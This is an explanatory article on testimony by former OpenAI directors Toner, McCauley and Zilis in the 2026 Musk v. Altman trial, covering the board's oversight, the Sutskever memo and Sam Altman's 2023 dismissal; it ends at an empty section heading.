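# What Shivon Zilis and other former OpenAI directors testified about board oversight and Sam Altman's candor

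## OpenAI's nonprofit board, Musk's lawsuit and the verdict

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2022 and 2023 the nonprofit's board still had legal control of the whole enterprise, including the business that took investors' money and sold products. Three directors from those years testified before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026. Shivon Zilis, a technology executive and investor, testified in person. The jury heard sworn pretrial depositions from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The former directors said that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner and McCauley also explained why the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, a year later.

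In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued the company, Altman, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, a reason unrelated to the board.

### A charity in charge of a company

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever were among OpenAI's founders. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to trial evidence reported in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). By 2017 the founders had concluded that the work would cost billions of dollars, more than they could expect from donors. They discussed adding a for-profit company and fell out over whether Musk would control it. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018.

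In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell shares in its future profits. Investors accepted that their returns would be capped, that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and that they would not choose who ran the company. The nonprofit controlled the entity that managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board could appoint and remove the chief executive of both the nonprofit and the subsidiary. Microsoft, which committed $13 billion over several deals, had no seat on that board in November 2023.

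Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can vote out its directors. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and they owed their legal duty to the nonprofit's stated purpose, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Their job was to pick the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, deal with conflicts of interest and check that the commercial business still served that purpose.

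Most of the outside directors had full-time jobs elsewhere. They learned about OpenAI largely from its managers, above all Altman, who was both their fellow director and the person they supervised. A board in that position depends on candor, meaning that the chief executive tells it fully and accurately what it needs to know to do its job. The chief executive has to volunteer this information, because directors can't ask about a product launch or a side investment they have never heard of.

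The directors who matter most to the dispute served as follows.

| Director | Time on the nonprofit board | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2015 to February 2018 | Co-founder and donor; later the plaintiff |
| Sam Altman | 2015 to 17 November 2023; again from March 2024 | Chief executive; defendant |
| Greg Brockman | Until 17 November 2023 | President and board chair; defendant |
| Ilya Sutskever | Until November 2023 | Chief scientist |
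| Adam D'Angelo | From 2018; stayed on after the dismissal | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site |
| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 to November 2023 | Independent director |
| Shivon Zilis | 2020 to March 2023 | Outside director with close personal ties to Musk |
| Helen Toner | Late 2021 to November 2023 | Independent director |

Zilis left the board eight months before it dismissed Altman. She was a director when ChatGPT came out, so she could describe first-hand what the board knew then, but she took no part in the discussions or vote that led to his dismissal. Two other outside directors, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd, also left during 2023. The three departures reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes were enough to remove a chief executive. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman.

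The dismissal and its reversal took five days in November 2023:

- **Friday 17 November.** The board removes Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid" in his communications with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. The board also removes Brockman as chair, and he resigns from the company.
- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return, and talks begin.
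- **Sunday 19 November.** The talks fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announces that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft.
- **Monday 20 November.** Most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, Sutskever among them, sign a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigns.
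- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. D'Angelo stays on it; Toner, McCauley and Sutskever do not.

### What Musk claimed and why Altman's candor came into it

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then withdrew that case and filed in federal court on 5 August 2024. An expanded complaint that November listed 26 claims. Just before trial, he dropped his fraud allegations, and Fortune (2026) counted two remaining claims against OpenAI and its leaders.

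Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Using it for something else is a breach. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring in advance, she indicated that the whole case might depend on whether Musk's gifts had created such a trust, as Fortune (2025) reported. The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Brockman had kept benefits that in fairness belonged elsewhere. The third, that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach, depended on the first.

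Musk had donated about $38 million. He cited his 2015 messages to Altman as evidence of the terms of his gifts. In them he called governance "critical" and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. The defendants answered that Musk's gifts had no terms specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent the money years ago. They added that a roughly $200 billion stake in the business now made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world.

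Musk asked for up to $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to him. He also asked the court to undo the company's 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

Musk's claims did not require proof that Altman had misled the board in 2023, and the evidence about his candor bore on them only indirectly. Musk's lawyers used Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft's part in reversing it, as further evidence that OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and had stopped serving the charity's mission. The argument has some force, because the board was supposed to hold the for-profit arm to the mission, and the nonprofit had little real control if its chief executive kept information from the board. But a chief executive can be less than candid with a board without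 misusing a donor's gift, so a jury could have believed all of Toner's and McCauley's testimony and still found no breach of trust.

Altman was a defendant and an important witness in his own defence, so testimony that colleagues had found him untruthful also gave jurors a reason to doubt what he told them about the founding years. In closing, Molo said that if jurors did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that no evidence or witness supported Musk.

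### The trial

Jury selection was on 27 April 2026. Musk testified first, in person, from 28 to 30 April. Zilis testified in the second week, which ran from 4 to 7 May. Jurors also heard recorded depositions from Toner and McCauley in May. Nadella testified on 11 May, and Altman and Brockman both testified in person during the trial. The lawyers made their closing arguments on 14 May. By then, jurors had heard from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026).

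*Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases on liability, including opening and closing arguments, and gave Microsoft eight. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's lawyers spent hours of their limited time on Altman's removal and return, which suggests that these events were important to Musk's strategy.

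How each director testified affects how much weight her testimony deserves. Lawyers for both sides questioned Zilis in front of the jurors. Jurors saw Toner and McCauley only in recorded excerpts that the lawyers had selected from questioning done before the trial. The judge allowed jurors to submit written questions, but they could not put any to Toner or McCauley, and no lawyer could confront either woman with what a later witness had said.

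Gonzalez Rogers also limited discussion of AI safety. Each side accused the other of caring too little about it, and she repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on it or arguing about it at length. When jurors asked questions about AI safety, she did not let the lawyers respond. She barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher called as an expert by Musk's side, from using the word "extinction", on the ground that it would prejudice the jury. Outside the jury's presence, she said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

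Some of the directors' evidence concerned safety reviews at OpenAI. Under her limits, that evidence was relevant to whether Altman had told the truth about the reviews. The court was not deciding whether the products were dangerous, and neither side had the chance to prove it either way.

### A verdict about dates

The jurors began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and took less than two hours. All nine agreed that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The deadline was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal.

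The two sides had given the jury different starting points for that clock. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm had existed since 2019, so any grievance was old by 2024. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023, and the removal of the caps on investors' profits. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground before trial because she considered the timing a disputed fact for the jury to weigh.

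Counted back from the federal filing, the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. ChatGPT's release and Altman's dismissal came after both dates, so the former directors' testimony about those events had almost no bearing on the question the jury answered.

Jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, as noted in MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), and both concerned the deadline. They made no finding on whether a trust existed, whether anyone breached it or whether Altman had been candid with the board. Some reports therefore overstated the verdict when they wrote that the jury had cleared OpenAI of breaching the trust.

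Molo called the defence "technical", and Musk complained of a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, disagreed, telling reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." Savitt has a point about Musk, since the jury had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when, and it rejected his account, but the verdict did not address Altman's honesty.

### The judge's ruling and the appeal

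The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. In March 2026 she had planned a single trial covering both liability and remedies. A month later she proposed splitting it, with an advisory jury for liability and the judge alone deciding remedies, and all the parties agreed (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). The remedies phase had just begun when the verdict came in, and the clerk interrupted Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, about an hour into his testimony.

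Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the verdict. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said (Michigan Public, 2026), adding that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. She dismissed the claims orally, including the one against Microsoft, and told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow.

That written ruling matters more than it would after an ordinary jury trial. Federal procedure requires a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, and an appeals court reviews those findings. The jurors' answers technically have "no standing" on appeal, Northwestern University law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), although using a jury can still make the outcome look more legitimate.

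Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The trial had covered only a few of his claims, and a losing party normally can't appeal until the court has finished with all of them. Molo said he would ask permission to appeal sooner.

On 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate Musk's antitrust claims and every other claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). By 10 July, Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, though the judge was sceptical of them, according to Swift and Wilts's *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026).

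As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Gonzalez Rogers has entered final judgment on the charitable-trust claims or Musk has filed his appeal. An appeal would first have to address whether he sued in time. A court could return to the question of breach, and to what the former directors said about Altman, only if Musk won on that point.

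## The former directors' case against Altman

Toner and McCauley told jurors that they had gradually stopped believing what Altman told them, and that directors in their position could not oversee OpenAI without believing him. They did not accuse him of any single terrible act. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both worked under Altman, supplied much of the evidence that persuaded the two directors.

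### Why a lack of candor could be enough on its own

When McCauley joined the board in November 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she thought would help OpenAI resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported from her deposition. She and Toner saw little of the company firsthand. In his own deposition, on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Sarah Eddy, the OpenAI lawyer questioning him, seemed to want to show that the two women were remote from the company. But his answers also help the directors' case, because a director who sees little of the company in person depends more on what the chief executive tells her.

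The former directors argue, roughly, that repeated lack of candor is a reason to dismiss a chief executive even if no single incident did harm, because the board can no longer count on hearing about the incidents that do. If a director learns that two of the ten things a chief executive told her last year were false, she has to decide whether to believe the other eight and whatever he tells her next year, even if neither falsehood hurt anyone. She has no independent way to check, and she can't run the company herself, but she can vote to replace him.

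David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired at $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, took much the same view. Molo asked him about the claim that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinions assumed that the facts Molo gave him were true, so his testimony doesn't show that Altman did any of these things.

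The principle is hard to argue with, but it depends heavily on the word "repeated". Directors who say that no single incident was decisive must point to many incidents, most of which happened as described.

### Toner's account of the decision

Musk's lawyers played about an hour of Toner's deposition, starting on 6 May. She said she was used to the board being poorly informed and was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's release from outside the boardroom. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), a live blog from the courtroom, reported that she took the board's ignorance as a sign that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She also testified that he did not give directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, Local News Matters reported.

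Toner said the move to dismiss Altman started when Sutskever asked to talk and told her he had serious concerns. Sutskever recalled that he and Toner had not been in frequent contact that year. As both a senior manager and a director, he could describe how Altman behaved when the outside directors were not in the room. Murati also brought complaints to the board. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner said the two executives' accounts had materially advanced the directors' own worries.

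Asked why the board had acted, Toner replied that the directors had talked among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", as Fortune (2026) quoted her. Her fullest list of reasons appears in a Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She named four things:

- Altman's "honesty and candor"
- his "resistance of board oversight"
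- the two executives' concerns about "his management practices"
- "his manipulation of board processes"

These complaints are of different kinds. A chief executive can answer every question truthfully and still resist oversight, for example by treating the board's approval as a formality. Manipulating the board's processes is worse because it interferes with how directors reach decisions. The management complaints alone could describe a chief executive who managed badly but was honest.

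The board seems to have acted in November 2023, rather than a year earlier, largely because of votes. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came after several directors left in quick succession. In court on 11 May 2026, he confirmed that he had thought about acting for at least a year and said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters. Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, had therefore been leaning that way long before the board examined any evidence together.

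The four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November, and he learned of it on a video call the next day.

### McCauley's "buckets of concerns"

Jurors saw McCauley's deposition on 7 May. She sorted the board's worries into "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leadership. Her list closely matches Toner's, as one would expect given that they made the decision together.

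McCauley emphasized disorder more than Toner did. She described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behavior, one every few months according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article. One example was Altman's statement about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The directors also doubted that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit arm, and she expected that "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

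Her most serious claim was that dishonesty had spread to other leaders at OpenAI, creating a "culture of lying and culture of deceit." If this is right, it strengthens the directors' argument considerably, because a board that distrusts its chief executive can normally ask his deputies, but that is little use if they are dishonest too. The claim is also the hardest part of her testimony to check. Piedmont Exedra reports that she said the board was *hearing about* a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" Altman, so at least some of this was other people's description of an office she rarely visited. The board could also still get some information from senior staff, since Sutskever and Murati both communicated with it.

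Cross-examining Altman, Molo summed all this up as an accusation of "creating a toxic culture of lying in OpenAI" and asked Altman whether he knew that McCauley had made it. Altman replied that he did "not hear" her testimony, Futurism reported.

### Where Zilis's evidence stops

Zilis supports only the earlier part of this case. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT was released, and that a proposed deal with Helion, an energy company in which Altman had invested, made her uneasy. When asked whether she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said there had been "a couple of instances", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

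Zilis had left the board before Altman was dismissed and had no first-hand knowledge of the decision. On the day of the dismissal she texted him, "I have no idea what's going on," and told him that she cared about him as a person. Lawyers later read the message aloud in court. She did not see the evidence that Sutskever gathered that autumn, so she can't confirm it. Her testimony does show that unease about how much Altman told the board began before Toner and McCauley decided to remove him, and that a director who considered him a friend shared it.

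### The Sutskever memo

After Sutskever talked to the independent directors about Altman, they asked him for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, but possibly from D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together. He recalled being asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page document and sent it to all three.

At the top of the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". He told Molo in the deposition that this was his view at the time and that he had already told the three directors so. He thought the appropriate action was "termination". He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent that to the board too.

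Sutskever sent the memos using a form of disappearing email because he worried that they would leak. He did not send the document to Altman, and explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". One can read this as good evidence that Sutskever had little trust in Altman. The secrecy also meant that nobody who might have disputed the contents saw them before the vote.

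Eddy went through the document with him section by section, asking how he knew what he had written, and he repeatedly named Murati as his source.

| What Sutskever wrote | Where he got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the startup investment firm that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
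| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, thought about a safety review | Screenshots from Murati | Kwon |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback | Material that included screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, an employee who had sat in on meetings between the two |
| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |

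When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had, and he did not remember discussing the idea with the other directors.

Some of the material was Sutskever's own. In one section, he described Altman telling him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When Eddy asked whether he had perceived this as lying, Sutskever's lawyer cut off the questioning. In another section, he faulted Altman over an older dispute with Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found the rival company Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever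 complained that Altman would neither accept nor reject those terms.

By 2025 Sutskever had doubts about his method. On whether Altman had supported or opposed the safety review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had not since learned any fact that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Second-hand knowledge could be very useful, he added, but it was "an invitation for further investigation".

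The parts of the memo that repeat someone's story, like the one about Y Combinator, are weak evidence. That story went from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors. The screenshots are better evidence, because a picture of a text message from Altman shows what he wrote no matter who passed it on, although that person chose which messages to include. The larger problem is that on many of the episodes the directors had one witness, Murati, whose evidence reached them by two routes. Toner spoke of concerns from two members of the management team, but these were less independent than that sounds, since Sutskever said that most of his screenshots, and perhaps all, came from Murati.

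McCauley remembered the document as "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and lies. Its length seems to have made an impression on her, and any assessment of the directors' judgment has to consider whether they took the document for more independent evidence than it was.

Sutskever had little to gain from putting his charges against Altman in writing. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when Altman was dismissed, according to the court record cited in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). At his deposition he still had a stake in the company and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. In court the following May, he again confirmed what he had written and said Altman's behavior had harmed trust and productivity at the company. He said he signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed,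 so his signature doesn't show that he had decided the charges were false.

### What Murati said for herself

Murati was not a director, but her testimony matters because so much of the memo can be traced to her. Jurors also saw it on video. She said that Altman told different people different things, undermined her ability to do her job and set executives against each other. According to Robertson and colleagues, the problems persisted after he returned to the company. She also said that he put off decisions on controversial subjects, or never made them, and told people what they wanted to hear.

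Such a habit could easily produce the contradictions Sutskever complained of. If two executives disagree and their boss tells each of them what that person hopes to hear, both will leave satisfied and later feel that he lied, even if he never meant to deceive anyone. For a board, the effect is much the same as deliberate deception, because directors still can't infer from his latest assurance what he has told somebody else.

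Murati had raised some of this with Altman long before the dismissal. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him directly, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her because she did not want to hear them from others. She also wrote that he often gave her two messages that seemed to conflict, saying that some area or person was failing but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong.

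The date helps the directors because it shows that Murati did not invent her grievances to justify the dismissal. The content helps them less, because in the passages Field quotes, Murati complains about pressure, confusion and being bypassed but does not call Altman a liar. At trial she described her concerns as "completely management related".

Murati also never endorsed what the directors did with her evidence. Within days of Altman's dismissal she was working for his return, and she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had influenced its decision. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, without realising "that she was the wind". Toner's frustration is understandable, but the directors were relying on a witness who did not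 think the facts she had given them justified losing the chief executive, at least once she saw that the company might collapse.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

One episode from that autumn gives the charge of manipulating the board's processes some definite content. It started with something Toner wrote.

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a white paper on AI safety. They mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her. By her account, he was "concerned about the content of the paper" because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI.

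It was reasonable for him to object, because a regulator might well quote a sitting director's criticism of her own company. Sutskever, who would vote with Toner a few weeks later, remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought it was strange for her to have written it. He said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a member of OpenAI's board. But Toner's job was to study the risks of AI at a Georgetown University research center, and she was already doing that work when she joined OpenAI's board. The criticism of the jailbreaks also did not originate with her.

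Sutskever testified under oath that he had discussed asking Toner to leave the board, at least with Altman, and had at one point expressed support for it. Her removal was therefore a real possibility. The disputed allegation is that Altman tried to help bring it about by telling a fellow director that McCauley wanted Toner removed, when McCauley had not said that.

If he did this, it is a very clear example of what the directors complained about. A director who is unsure about removing a colleague will find it easier to agree if he hears that another director already does. If the next director is told the same thing, a majority can form around a view that nobody held at the start. OpenAI's directors chose the board's members themselves, so a chief executive who could do this would have a large say in who supervised him. The scheme would fail once the directors compared what they had been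 told, but they would have to think of doing so.

The evidence for the specific statement is weaker than the evidence for the discussions around it. Toner testified that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" as a way of steering them, as quoted in The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). That fits the allegation well, but a habit doesn't establish what Altman said in one conversation. Sutskever's admission makes the story more plausible in the same limited way. An innocent explanation is also possible, since McCauley might have said something mildly critical of the paper that Altman took, or chose to take, as a wish to see Toner go. McCauley, Altman and whoever he was talking to are best placed to settle the question.

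### From "not consistently candid" to "lying"

The board announced that Altman was "not consistently candid" but gave no examples, and its announcement was much milder than what the directors later told the court. Two days after the announcement, they said in a second statement that his "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Toner gave her side to the Wall Street Journal that December and accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back, Fortune (2023) reported. In May 2024, she said on a podcast that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and resorted "in some cases" to "outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024). In the depositions that jurors saw, the directors spoke of lies, deceit and manipulation.

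These words have different meanings. A chief executive who never mentions a product launch has not been candid, but he has not lied. The announcement also covered only what Altman told the board, while much of the testimony concerned how he treated his executives. A sceptic could say that the former directors' accusations grew each time they repeated them.

The memo is the best evidence against that suspicion. Sutskever had written the word "lying" at the top of it before the board announced anything, so the directors had already seen the harsher accusation and chose gentler language for the public. The second statement, about supervision, dates from the weekend of the dismissal. On the main points, Toner and McCauley did not make up new reasons for the trial. The 2023 wording is also easier to defend than some of what came later, because it covers silence and half-truths as well as lies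 and does not require proof of Altman's intent.

But the announcement gave OpenAI's employees no evidence for its conclusion, and people began to speculate. One theory, which Toner later denied, was that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Murati, who had supplied many of the screenshots, testified that the board itself "wasn't transparent" about why it had fired Altman.

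## Altman's and OpenAI's answer

Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). But by his account, four directors dismissed him as chief executive without giving him a hearing, would not tell him why, and nearly destroyed the organization they were supposed to protect.

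Altman's honesty and the board's conduct are separate questions, since a board can treat a dishonest chief executive unfairly. OpenAI has much better evidence on the board's conduct, and some of it comes from people who helped remove him.

### Altman's account of the dismissal

Altman testified that on the video call of 17 November 2023, the directors told him he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. He said he was completely shocked. He recalled warning them that announcing the decision in a blog post would throw the company into chaos and telling them that it was "a terrible way to execute it", according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The directors answered that it was too late to stop the post. Altman has an obvious interest in remembering that he predicted the chaos, but it did start within a day.

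Altman described what followed as a "fog of war". Employees started quitting, and he went to Brockman's house to work out how to steady the company. He was soon on calls with board members about returning, although he was angry and expected to clean up a mess he had not made. He was tempted to do pure research at Microsoft, where he thought he would have an easier life and make a lot of money. He said he went back because he cared about the mission and the people.

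When Musk's lawyer, Molo, kept returning to the phrase "consistently candid", Altman said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason." He added that "they asked me to come back the next morning" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). This is a fair point, because directors who distrust their chief executive would not normally invite him back within a day.

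His messages from that weekend give him some support. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Field reports. When Murati told him that the directors were set on his leaving, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But staff were resigning and investors were pressing the board by then, so the directors could have discussed his return while still believing everything they had said about him. Murati also told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", so they evidently had reasons and had explained them to her, though not to him.

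"Misunderstandings" describes some of the directors' complaints better than others. The word could cover the disputed remark about Toner's resignation that Altman allegedly made to Sutskever (Field and Lopatto, 2026), since Altman may have misheard or exaggerated what a colleague had said. It's harder to apply to silence, because a director who isn't told about a product launch hasn't misunderstood anything. Altman also denied only an intent to deceive, which answers the accusation of lying but not the milder charge in the board's original announcement.

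### Molo's questions about honesty

Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy", and Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked about lying in general, Altman conceded that he had surely been untruthful at "some times in my life" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo told him that was not the question and asked again, and Altman answered, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

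For more than ten minutes, Molo went through people who had called Altman dishonest, including Sutskever, Murati and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Altman acknowledged that business associates had called him a liar ("I have heard people say that") but did not agree with them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wanted Molo to move on and reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

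Most of this exchange is weak evidence about November 2023. Nobody can honestly claim never to have lied, and a witness who claimed it would be less believable. The weight of a list of accusers depends on what each of them saw. Jurors could reasonably have held it against Altman that he answered the question about misleading people only after Molo repeated it, but that is a judgement about his behaviour in the witness box.

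At one point, Molo came close to showing that Altman had contradicted himself. Altman testified that Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, Musk's car company, but in his deposition he had said he was not sure one way or the other. Altman asked to see the top of the transcript for context, and Molo refused. Even if the inconsistency was real, it concerned talks with Musk in OpenAI's early years and has no direct bearing on what Altman told Toner and McCauley.

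Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, afterwards called the case against Altman "character assassination" and said Altman had answered honestly under intense pressure. His criticism was partly fair, because general questions about character gave Altman little to rebut. But it also covered testimony from Altman's former colleagues about particular events.

### A decision made without hearing the other side

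Toner conceded much of what OpenAI says about how the board reached its decision. In the part of her deposition that jurors saw on 7 May, she acknowledged that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side. She also acknowledged that the directors had not pulled either man's personnel file or taken input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, also criticized the process. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that "the process was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but the directors examined the evidence only briefly and left out people he had named. His memo listed Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, as a witness to one episode, and as far as Sutskever knew, no director ever spoke to Welinder.

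Altman's complaint that nobody heard him is about accuracy as well as fairness. He might have been able to show the directors messages that changed the meaning of Murati's screenshots. Jason Kwon could have told them in a single conversation what he had really said about the disputed safety review. Such checks would have either given the board a much stronger case to put to the staff or kept it from dismissing a chief executive over things he hadn't done.

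The directors' answer is that they could not safely investigate Altman while he was in charge. Sutskever kept the memo from him for that reason, and McCauley's testimony is consistent with it. She said the board did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in the information reaching it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Directors who already doubt what a chief executive tells them would also have to check his explanation of the evidence.

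This is a good reason to gather the first evidence in secret, but not to dismiss Altman immediately afterward. The board could have put him on leave, announced that a law firm would investigate, and decided after the firm reported. The employees might have revolted anyway, and Altman would have had time to organize support. But the directors would have had something to tell people who asked what he had done, and he would have had a hearing.

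### Why the board said so little

The directors find it harder to defend their silence after the dismissal. In their Sunday statement they called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", but again gave no examples. Employees were deciding whether to leave, and the board was asking them to take a serious accusation on trust. Even Zilis, a director until that March, didn't know what was going on.

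One likely reason for the silence is that the best examples would have exposed Murati, the new interim chief executive, as their source, though this is an inference. Toner seems to have expected Murati to defend the decision herself. Toner said Murati did not want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done, and did not seem to understand that "she had a pivotal role to play" in that. Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

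Murati's messages show how much she and the board disagreed. She told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement. When the board chose Emmett Shear to replace her, she told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

Toner's criticism of Murati may be fair, but it also counts against the board. The directors' plan depended on her public support, yet they did not first make sure she would give it. Before telling several hundred people that their chief executive had gone, the board should have known who would explain the decision and what that person would say.

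### The staff letter

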